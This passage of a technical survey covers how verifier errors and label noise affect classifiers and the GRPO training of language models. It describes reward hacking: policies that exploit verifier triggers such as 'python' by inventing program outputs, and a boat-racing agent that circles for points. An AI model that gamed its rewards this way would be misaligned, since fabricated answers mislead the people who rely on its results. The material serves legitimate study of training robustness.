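Suppose 5% of legitimate emails are bank notices with a valid digital signature, which no spam message has. The notices look like phishing, so users report 70% of them as spam but label all other mail correctly. The average false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%, and J(x) is at least 0.3 everywhere. Yet the noisy probability of spam for a signed notice is 0.7, so the best classifier for the noisy labels flags them all. The table compares this case with two others, assuming that half of all mail is legitimate.

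| Noise | Wrong labels among all mail | η̃ for signed notices | η̃ for other legitimate mail | η̃ for spam | Risk of the best classifier for noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of signed notices | 1.75% | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 45% of signed notices | 1.125% | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of all mail | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

Symmetric noise at 40% produces more than 20 times as many wrong labels as the errors on signed notices, but it doesn't change the best classifier. The best classifier changes only if most labels are wrong for some input, and you can't tell that from the average noise rate. Verifier errors that depend on the response can have the same structure, with the feature that triggers the error in place of the signature.

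Knowing the average rates doesn't help either. A learner that treated the noise as class-conditional, with ρ⁺ = 0.035 and ρ⁻ = 0, would move its threshold to ρ⁺ + J/2 = 0.5175, and the notices would still be above it. A threshold between 0.7 and 1 would work, because users in this example never mislabel spam. But if they also missed 35% of some kind of spam, that spam would have a noisy probability of 0.65, below that of the notices, and no single threshold could separate the classes.

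### Bounded noise and computing time

The Massart model rules out such regions because its bound on the flip probability ρ(x) is less than one half. Within that bound, an adversary may choose the rate for each example. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places the model between symmetric noise, where the rate is the same everywhere, and the agnostic model, where an adversary can flip any small constant fraction of the labels. By the argument above, Massart noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. Theorists understand well how many examples a learner needs, but limiting the computing time is difficult even for halfspaces, the linear classifiers that label everything on one side of a plane as positive.

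If some halfspace classifies every email correctly, it also has the fewest expected disagreements with the noisy labels, so a learner with unlimited time could search for it. The unhinged loss makes this search unnecessary under symmetric noise, because the noise only rescales the average of y · x. But as Menon and colleagues point out, noise that varies with x weights each example by 1 − 2ρ(x), which can change the average's direction.

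Consider two equally common positive examples, (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Without noise, the average of y · x is (0.5, 0.5), and a classifier with these weights gives both examples a positive score. With 40% noise on both, the average shrinks to (0.1, 0.1) and both predictions remain correct. With 40% noise on only the second example, the average is (0.9, −0.3). The second example then scores −0.9 − 0.6 = −1.5, so the classifier gets it wrong, even though half as many labels are wrong as when both examples are noisy.

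This example defeats only one method, but finding any efficient method took decades after Sloan raised the question in 1988. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), until recently nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could reach an error of even 49% when the noise rate was at most 1%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an algorithm whose error is at most ρmax + ε and whose running time grows polynomially with the number of features and 1/ε.

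This error is the rate of disagreement with the noisy labels. Under symmetric noise, the guarantee would be close to the best possible, since even the correct halfspace disagrees with a fraction ρ of the labels. Under Massart noise, the correct halfspace disagrees only at the average noise rate, which may be far below the maximum. If 1% of emails have 40% noise and the rest have none, the correct halfspace disagrees with 0.4% of the labels, but the algorithm guarantees only an error of about 40%. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) notes that all known algorithms have this limitation, and uses ideas from cryptography to argue that the problem is inherently hard.

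Assumptions about the features make the task easier. For instance, polynomial-time algorithms exist when the examples are spread uniformly over a sphere. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm for Gaussian features. If ρmax is below one half and neither class is very rare, its running time is polynomial in the number of features, d. If the noise may reach one half, the running time grows to roughly d raised to the power log(1/ε). The paper shows that this running time is nearly the best possible for statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data.

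### The error that more data cannot remove

Im and Grigas drop the requirement that each flip probability stays below one half. They assume only that ρ⁺(x) + ρ⁻(x) is at most some τ < 1 at every point, which allows cases like the signed notices. They then ask how well a learner does if it ignores the noise and simply minimises its average loss on the noisy labels. With a probability of at least 1 − 4δ, its true loss exceeds the lowest in its class by at most

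3Cτ + 4G(n).

C limits how much the loss on an example can change when its label flips, and is 1 for the 0–1 loss. G(n), which also depends on δ, is the usual error from having only n examples. As n grows, G(n) goes to zero but the term 3Cτ remains.

A short argument for the 0–1 loss shows where such a term comes from. If a share w of all labels are wrong, a classifier's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels differs from its risk by at most w. The learner's chosen classifier may look better than it is by w, and the best classifier may look worse than it is by w, so the chosen classifier's risk can exceed the best one's by up to 2w, even with unlimited data. For the signed notices, 2w is 3.5%, and the actual excess is 2.5%. Im and Grigas's bound is looser. With τ = 0.7, 3τ is above 1, so the bound is uninformative, though their proof also works with the average of ρ⁺(x) + ρ⁻(x) in place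 of τ, which gives 5.25%. Under 40% symmetric noise, all of these bounds are far too pessimistic, since the best classifier doesn't change.

Other methods might do better than ignoring the noise, but Im and Grigas prove that no method can guarantee an expected excess risk below τ/16 from noisy labels alone, no matter how many labels it has. Their proof uses a distribution on three points, a, b and c. Examples at a are always positive, those at c are always negative, and three quarters of all examples are at b. There are two possible worlds, which differ only at b. For τ = 0.4, they are as follows.

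| At point b | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of positives | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Positives that the noise flips | 20% | 0 |
| Negatives that the noise flips | 0 | 20% |
| Noisy share of positives | 50% | 50% |

The correct prediction at b is positive in World 1 and negative in World 2, but the noisy data look the same in both, so any learner is wrong at b with probability at least one half in one of the worlds. A wrong prediction adds 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19 percentage points, to the risk, so the expected increase in that world is at least 9 points. The general bound gives only 2.5 points because the proof uses looser inequalities. Im and Grigas describe the bound as proportional to the average noise rate. In the theorem, τ is a maximum, but in this construction it is proportional to the average, since the average of ρ⁺(x) + ρ⁻(x) is 3τ/8 if a and c have no noise.

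The construction includes points a and c because theories of class-conditional noise often rely on such anchor points, where the true label is certain. If ρ⁻ is constant, the share of negative labels at a gives its value for the whole dataset, but if ρ⁻ varies with the features, that share gives only its value at a. The construction also satisfies a common assumption that limits how many examples have η(x) close to 1/2, so adding that assumption doesn't help either.

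The signed notices have the same ambiguity. If 70% of the labels in a region are "spam", the mail there could be legitimate but often reported, or it could be spam that users miss 30% of the time. More labels from the same users can't distinguish the two cases, but correct labels for a few of the notices could. Im and Grigas therefore conclude that a learner needs either clean examples or strong assumptions about the noise. Among the existing methods they cite, one uses examples cleaned by human experts, another assumes that the noise acts on separate parts of each example, and a third requires a confidence score for each label. An assumption helps only if it is true. If the notices are legitimate, a learner that assumes every flip probability is below one half will wrongly conclude that they are spam.

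Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, describe more precisely when the lasting error is large. They define the relative signal strength at x as (η̃(x) − 1/2)/(η(x) − 1/2), or zero if this ratio is negative. It measures how much of the evidence for the correct decision remains after the noise. Under 40% symmetric noise, it is 0.2 everywhere. In the mail example, it is zero for the signed notices and 1 for all other mail. If the strength exceeds κ for all but a share ε of the examples, a learner that minimises disagreements with the noisy labels has an expected excess risk of at most ε plus a term of order (1/κ) · √(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. V measures the flexibility of the class of classifiers, which must contain the best classifier for the noisy labels.

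With symmetric noise, ε is zero for any κ below 0.2, so the excess risk approaches zero as the data grow, although the sampling term is about five times as large as with clean labels. With the signed notices, ε is 2.5%, and the learner loses exactly that much. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, no learner can guarantee a loss below ε/2 without further assumptions. The gap between ε and ε/2 exists because a learner that knew which emails had unreliable labels could guess at random on those and be right half the time.

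## The view that verifier errors slow learning but do not change its outcome

Noisy labels can cause lasting errors in a classifier by shifting its threshold or distorting its training loss. Neither problem affects a policy that maximises its average reward if the verifier's errors are random and J is positive. Rad and colleagues build on this to develop a theory of GRPO training, which they test on programming problems.

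### Why every policy keeps its rank

Let s be the probability that a policy answers a given prompt correctly. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and an incorrect one with probability ρ⁺, so the policy's expected verifier reward on this prompt is

E[r̃] = (1 − ρ⁻) · s + ρ⁺ · (1 − s) = ρ⁺ + J · s.

If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the average reward over all prompts has the same form, with the policy's overall accuracy in place of s. Two policies whose accuracies differ by d therefore differ by J · d in average verifier reward. With ρ⁺ = 0.20 and J = 0.65, as in the hand-graded sample above, a policy that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.46, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.59.

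When J is positive, the more accurate of any two policies always has the higher average verifier reward, even when a network can represent only a limited set of policies. If a policy's average reward is one percentage point below the highest achievable, its accuracy is 1/J points below the highest achievable, or about 1.5 points in the example.

Classification needs more than a positive J. If ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, for example, a classifier that cuts at 1/2 labels everything positive. A policy needs no such cutoff, because it only has to move probability from responses with lower average reward to responses with higher average reward. With the same error rates, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and incorrect ones receive 0.6, so the policy still gains by producing more correct responses.

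The trouble with convex losses doesn't arise either, because expected reward is linear in the rewards. It is the sum, over responses, of each response's probability times its average reward, so averaging over random flips replaces each true reward r∗ with ρ⁺ + J · r∗.

Random errors make it harder to tell which policy is better. They multiply the measured difference in accuracy between two policies by J, while the verdicts vary about as much as before. When both policies are right about half the time and the two error rates are equal, detecting a given difference in accuracy takes about 1/J² times as many graded responses, or four times as many at J = 0.5. This is the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² from Angluin and Laird's bound.

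### What the errors do to GRPO's advantages

GRPO doesn't follow the average reward exactly, because it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which noise changes. Rad and colleagues analyse this by treating each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with uncertain rewards. The options are "reasoning modes", or recurring ways of answering the prompt, and each is either correct or incorrect. The incorrect mass, p = 1 − s, is the total probability the policy gives to incorrect modes.

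The verifier accepts a share q = ρ⁺ + J · (1 − p) of all responses. In a large group, the average reward is therefore q and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q from the average reward of each kind of response and dividing by σ gives

average advantage of a correct response = (1 − ρ⁻ − q)/σ = J · p/σ,
average advantage of an incorrect response = (ρ⁺ − q)/σ = −J · (1 − p)/σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. With a perfect verifier it is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares these two gaps when both error rates are 0.2, which gives J = 0.6.

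| Correct responses | Acceptance rate q | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, both error rates 0.2 | Noisy gap as share of clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.33 | 1.37 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 3.33 | 1.37 | 41% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 10.05 | 1.48 | 15% |

When half of the responses are correct, the noise leaves the standard deviation at 0.5, so the gap shrinks only by the factor J. When correct responses are rare or very common, a perfect verifier gives nearly uniform verdicts, and dividing by their small standard deviation produces large advantages. Noise increases this standard deviation, so dividing by it amplifies the advantages less.

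The gap stays positive even when most rewards go to incorrect responses. In the first row, 18 of every 26 accepted responses are incorrect, a hacked share of 69%. But the verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and only 20% of incorrect ones, so the average update still makes correct responses more likely.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the whole gradient of the reward term. On each prompt, the expected gradient with noise is the clean gradient multiplied by J · σ_clean/σ_noisy, which is the percentage in the last column. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor is J. In both cases, noise doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient on a given prompt.

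These formulas use the expected mean and standard deviation, but real groups are small, so the distribution of errors within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that equal expected rewards need not produce equal expected advantages. If all the verdicts in a group flip together with probability ρ, every advantage changes sign with that probability, so its expected value is 1 − 2ρ times the clean one. Independent flips can instead change the order of responses within the group. In a group of four with one correct response, the correct response has a clean advantage of 1.73. At a flip rate of 10%, its expected advantage is 1.39 if all the verdicts flip together and 1.35 if they flip independently.

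### The equation for incorrect responses

To describe a whole training run, Rad and colleagues first consider a policy with one correct and one incorrect mode. A single parameter sets the log-odds of the incorrect mode. The average update lowers this parameter by η · p(1 − p) · J/σ, where η is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes p itself by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

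dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where t counts updates. Everything except J on the right-hand side is positive as long as p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J > 0, the incorrect mass falls towards zero.
- If J = 0, the average update is zero, and only random fluctuations move the policy.
- If J < 0, the incorrect mass rises towards one.

With several correct and incorrect modes, the equation gains a positive factor that depends on how evenly the probability is spread among them. Noise still enters only through J/σ, which multiplies the speed of every mode equally. For any positive J, the average path therefore passes through the same sequence of policies as with a perfect verifier, but at a different speed, which is the reasoning behind "rate, not fate". For example, the correct mode that starts out most probable eventually displaces the other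 correct modes, with or without noise.

The derivation assumes small updates and responses that come from the current policy. Rad and colleagues show that clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability, has no first-order effect under these assumptions. Clipping can matter when updates are larger, and Plesner and colleagues show that the simple scaling of gradients then no longer holds. The equation also leaves out the randomness of finite groups, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. This randomness shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size.

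### How much slower learning becomes

Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training at J = 0.5 needs about twice as many updates as training with a perfect verifier. But for GRPO, the slowdown also depends on the policy's current accuracy, because the ratio of the gaps does. When both error rates are 0.2, solving the equation gives about 1.9 times as many updates as with a perfect verifier to go from 10% to 90% correct, and about 4.5 times as many to go from 90% to 99%.

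The last stretch is slow because of false negatives. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation approaches zero as the policy improves, so each rare failure gets a very large negative advantage. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, the standard deviation levels off at √(ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)), and failures no longer stand out as much. Late in training, the incorrect mass is approximately

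p ≈ √(ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)) / (ηJt) if ρ⁻ > 0,
p ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²) if ρ⁻ = 0.

Reducing the incorrect mass from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total number of updates by 10 in the first case, but by only about 3.2 in the second. False positives don't prevent the faster decline, because they become rare as the incorrect responses do. Two verifiers with the same J can therefore lead to the same outcome at very different speeds.

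### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and drew eight responses per prompt. Training lasted 1,410 updates, or two passes over the data, with no KL penalty. They treated the verdicts of each problem's test suite as the true rewards and flipped them independently at chosen rates. They measured how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaging over five runs for each setting. The model's accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

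| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory. The model improved in every setting with positive J, hardly changed at J = 0 and lost almost all its ability at J = −0.1. It improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs or accepted 70% of incorrect ones.

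The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that noise does not change the final result. All the noisy runs ended below the clean one, by 2.2 points at J = 0.7 and by 4.8 or 6.2 points at J = 0.3. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the runs might have been approaching the same level at different speeds or approaching different levels. Rad and colleagues write that they "remain agnostic about the exact asymptotic behavior". Either way, noise produces a worse model for a fixed training budget, as Gupta and Joshi's survey also notes.

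The two runs at J = 0.3 show that the type of error matters as well, since false negatives did less damage than false positives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas a verifier without false negatives should do better, and in these runs it did worse. Their formula for the advantage gap explains the result better, because the runs were still at an early stage. If 12.8% of responses to a prompt are correct, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When most responses are wrong, false positives make the verdicts more varied, which weakens the reward for a rare success, while false negatives don't. With groups of eight, the difference is smaller, about 0.75 against 0.60. In the run with false negatives, about 73% of such groups would contain no accepted response and so provide no learning signal.

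The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation suggests. At the starting accuracy, the gap is about an eighth as large as at J = 0.7, yet the model's accuracy changed about twice as much. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, which automatically get a reward of zero if they exceed the length limit. This would add false negatives and make J more negative during training. If so, the error rates didn't stay fixed, and a verifier with J only slightly above zero might not be safe either.

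The experiment tests random errors, whereas the false positives of real test suites are persistent. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models with such a suite. Over 400 updates, the false positives' share of responses neither grew nor died out in two model families, and it declined in a third.

### Where the outcome changes even in theory

#### A penalty for leaving the reference model

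The KL penalty subtracts β · KL from the reward, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, usually the model before training. With random errors, the objective on one prompt becomes

ρ⁺ + J · s − β · KL = ρ⁺ + J · (s − (β/J) · KL).

The constant ρ⁺ and the positive factor J don't affect which policy is best. Training with a noisy verifier and a penalty of β therefore has the same optimum as training with a perfect verifier and a penalty of β/J. The noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

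The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and β is 0.25. With a perfect verifier (J = 1), the odds become 0.25 × exp(4) ≈ 13.6, which is an accuracy of 0.93. At J = 0.5, they become 0.25 × exp(2) ≈ 1.85, which is an accuracy of 0.65. Longer training can't close this gap, because 0.65 is the accuracy at the optimum of the noisy objective. Halving β would restore the accuracy to 0.93, but the designer needs to know J to choose the right reduction.

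GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these numbers but not the conclusion. El Mansouri and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy after each round of GRPO with a KL penalty. They prove that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, though it stays above the reference model's. With the same reference accuracy and β as above, and both error rates at 0.25 (so J is again 0.5), the formula gives a final accuracy of about 0.96, compared with almost 1 for a perfect verifier. The penalty matters less here because dividing by a standard deviation below one enlarges the rewards relative to β.

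In Rad and colleagues' model, a KL penalty similarly makes the incorrect mass settle strictly between 0 and 1. This level is below the reference model's if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero and above it if J is negative. So the penalty also prevents the complete collapse that a misleading verifier would otherwise cause.

#### Error rates that differ between prompts

A verifier may judge short numerical answers well and long algebraic expressions badly, even if its errors on each prompt are random. El Mansouri and colleagues allow for this by giving each prompt x its own rates, ρ⁺(x) and ρ⁻(x). The average verifier reward is then

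average over prompts of [ρ⁺(x) + J(x) · s(x)].

The first term is the same for every policy, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. The second weights each prompt's success probability by J(x), so prompts with a reliable verifier count for more. If J(x) is positive for every prompt, a policy that is the best possible on every prompt still earns the most reward. But the weights can change how policies rank when they do better on different prompts.

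Suppose half of the prompts are arithmetic problems with J = 0.9 and half are word problems with J = 0.3. The table compares two policies and omits the average of ρ⁺(x), which is the same for both.

| Policy | Arithmetic | Word problems | True accuracy | Verifier reward minus average ρ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.420 |
| B | 60% | 70% | 65% | 0.375 |

Policy A receives more reward even though policy B is more accurate. A network that can't do equally well on both kinds of problem may therefore end up with the wrong balance between them, however long it trains. The same happened with the two spam filters whose mistakes fell in regions with different noise rates. GRPO's weights differ because it also divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, but they still depend on the error rates.

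A positive average J doesn't guarantee a positive J on every prompt. For example, a misprint in the answer key for one prompt makes ρ⁻ equal to 1 on that prompt, so J is at most zero. We then can't expect training to make correct answers to that prompt more likely, however accurate the verifier is on the others.

#### Prompts that the model never solves

The factor p²(1 − p)² in Rad and colleagues' equation is zero when p = 1, which means the policy never produces a correct response to the prompt. Under the equation, accuracy on that prompt then stays at zero for any value of J. Even a perfect verifier doesn't help, because there is no correct response to reward. On such prompts, noise leaves the outcome unchanged only in the sense that clean training fails too. Very low success rates have nearly the same effect, since at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 the factor is about 60,000 times smaller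 than at one half.

A perfect verifier rejects every response to these prompts, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the false positive rate is 0.2, the verifier accepts some responses and rejects others in about 83% of groups of eight. The policy then learns to prefer some wrong responses to others at random. These updates average out to zero over many groups, but each one changes parameters that the network uses for other prompts.

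## The view that errors tied to the response change what is learned

In Rad and colleagues' model, the verifier is equally likely to accept any incorrect response, so a policy gains nothing by changing how it gets a problem wrong. When errors depend on the response, the policy can gain from such changes, because a wrong answer that contains a trigger can receive as much reward as a correct one.

### Many policies with full reward

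Suppose a verifier accepts all correct responses and also every wrong response that contains a trigger. Let s be the share of a policy's responses that are correct and h the share that are wrong but contain the trigger. The average verifier reward is then

E[r̃] = s + h.

Every policy with s + h = 1 earns the highest possible reward, whatever its accuracy, whereas only a fully accurate policy earns it when errors are random and J is positive.

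| Policy | Correct | Wrong, with trigger | Wrong, without trigger | Average verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0.90 |

Policy D is far more accurate than B or C but earns less than either, so the reward no longer ranks policies by accuracy.

A trigger can also work only some of the time. If the verifier accepts triggered wrong responses with probability a and correct ones with probability 1 − ρ⁻, correct responses remain the best choice as long as a is below 1 − ρ⁻. This is the same as requiring J to be positive among the triggered responses alone. When ρ⁻ is 0.15, a wrong answer with a trigger that works 90% of the time is accepted more often than a correct answer without the trigger, which is accepted 85% of the time. The mislabelled bank notices changed the best classifier once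 more than half of their labels were wrong, but the change affected only the notices, whereas a policy can move all of its responses to the trigger.

If many policies earn full reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, and that policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. Correct responses and wrong responses with the trigger both earn full reward, so they keep their original ratio. Suppose the reference model gives 20% correct responses, 8% wrong ones with the trigger and 72% other wrong ones. The accuracy at the optimum then stays below 20/28, or 71%, however weak the penalty is. With random errors and the same initial J of 0.90, a weak enough penalty would allow an accuracy close to 100%.

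Without a penalty, the modes' initial probabilities determine which one takes over. In Rad and colleagues' bandit model, the most probable correct mode displaces the others because an update changes each mode's parameter in proportion to that mode's current probability. This calculation uses only rewards, so it applies equally to a wrong mode that the verifier always accepts. If the 20% of correct responses all use one method, that method displaces the triggered mode, which starts at 8%, and accuracy goes to 100%. If they are split among three methods with 7%, 7% and 6%, the triggered mode is the largest, and accuracy goes to zero. The verifier, the initial accuracy and the initial J are the same in both cases. As the verifier comes to accept nearly all responses, the advantages approach zero and the displacement slows, so an actual run may stall at a mixture of modes.

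### An index that moves with the policy

As a trigger spreads, the false positive rate rises with it:

ρ⁺ = h / (1 − s).

In the last example, if training removes all wrong responses without the trigger, ρ⁺ rises from 0.08/0.80 = 0.10 to 1 and J falls from 0.90 to 0. If the verifier also rejects a tenth of the correct responses, J ends at −0.10. Error rates measured on a hand-graded sample from before training describe the responses the policy wrote then, and may not hold for later ones.

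Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates may drift during training, and say that their equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment. This can fail when some wrong responses earn more than others. For example, a policy might have one correct mode at 10%, a triggered wrong mode at 80% and another wrong mode at 10%. If the verifier gives the first two a reward of 1 and the third 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both accepted modes are 0.1 above it. Leaving out the factors common to all modes, an update raises the correct mode's parameter by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the triggered mode's by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and lowers the third's by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A mode gains probability only if its parameter changes by more than the probability-weighted average, which is 0.056. The correct mode's change is smaller than that, so accuracy drops even though J is positive, at 1 − 0.8/0.9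 = 0.11.

These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a network shares its parameters across prompts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the random-error theory does not yet have a counterpart for exploitable errors under group-relative training. They suggest starting from an older theory of corrupted rewards.

### What a few corrupted rewards can do

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. In some states the observed reward differs from the true one. These errors persist, so repeated visits don't average them out. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points by circling in a lagoon and lost every race.

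They measure failure by regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can go to any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful (for instance, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more). Even then, they construct a set of environments where an agent that maximises observed reward has a worst-case average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the agent gets a true reward of 0.01 per step when it could get 1.

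The proof resembles Im and Grigas's argument, which uses two worlds that produce the same noisy labels. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best. But the same observations could come from an environment in which that state has the lowest true reward, 1/n, and the state that looks worst has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen, and the agent can't tell the two environments apart because it learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise expected true reward can do just as badly.

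For a verifier, the construction amounts to one false positive paired with one false negative. The theorem rules out any general guarantee based only on the number of errors being small. It covers the worst case in a class of environments built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that two errors in a typical verifier ruin training.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues looked for such effects in language models. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added errors to the program's verdicts. They trained the models only on the faulty verdicts and used the exact ones to record the true reward of every response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drawing four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. No problem appeared twice, so repeated practice could not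 distort the measurements.

They sort the results by how the true reward changes during training. In a delayed run, it lags behind the true reward of a run with a perfect verifier but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles at a lower level, and in a collapse, it eventually falls. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of first attempts that were correct, on 500 fresh problems after training.

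| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Random false positives, 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 | Delay |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Random false negatives, 20% | 85.3 | 89.2 | Delay |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects answers with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Rejects answers without a displayed formula | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
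| Accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the key | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2% at the temperature used in training (temperature controls how random the responses are). At a lower temperature, the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3%, so much of its later rise to a plateau of 64% to 69% may come from more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

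The verifier that tolerated approximate answers led to a plateau. By about step 50, its false positive rate was close to 1, so it accepted almost every response. Most groups then gave no learning signal, and training stalled while many answers were still only roughly right.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its step-by-step reasoning and put the word at the beginning. With "python", it learned to write a short program and then make up the program's output. For example, it answered 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637. In both cases, training reinforced a whole way of answering that included the word, rather than just adding the word to an otherwise unchanged answer.

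After its pass@1 plateaued, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" could still solve nearly all the problems, but less reliably than the model trained with a perfect verifier. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% for the perfect-verifier model. The model trained with "python" solved only 4.0%.

The three outcomes also appeared with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They did not fully carry over to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect. Accepting approximate answers made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers put little pressure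 on it to improve.

### Which triggers do damage

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

C(t) = the average of A∗ over all responses that contain t,

where A∗ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given. In the four-response example near the beginning, a phrase that occurs only in the wrong responses, C and D, has a conditional advantage of −1, while one that occurs in D and in A, which is correct, has a conditional advantage of 0. A positive value means that the phrase goes along with good answers, even if it does nothing to produce them.

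They tested the idea on OLMo, using three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of 10,240 responses from the untrained model. They trained a separate policy for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The verifier accepted any response that contained the chosen phrase.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
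|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first phrase came from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. As the policy learned to write correct answers without "let me verify", responses with the phrase became less common, and the final reward was close to that of clean training.

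This pattern fits the bandit model, in which an incorrect mode that the verifier accepts can prevail over correct ones if it is common but usually does not if it is rare. But the evidence covers only phrases that appeared in at least 5% of responses at the start, so we can infer little from it about a loophole that a policy finds once in 10,000 attempts. Each phrase had only one run, and a time limit ended 18 of the runs early.

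The trigger's reliability also matters. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100, though it did not reach the clean level. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. The comparison between a and 1 − ρ⁻ explains this better than the low conditional advantage that Gupta and Joshi cite, which is calculated from true rewards and does not depend on how often the trigger works. Correct responses earned 1 on average, compared with 0.8 or 0.5 for triggered wrong ones, so the reward favoured correct responses again.

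### A smaller tolerance with worse results

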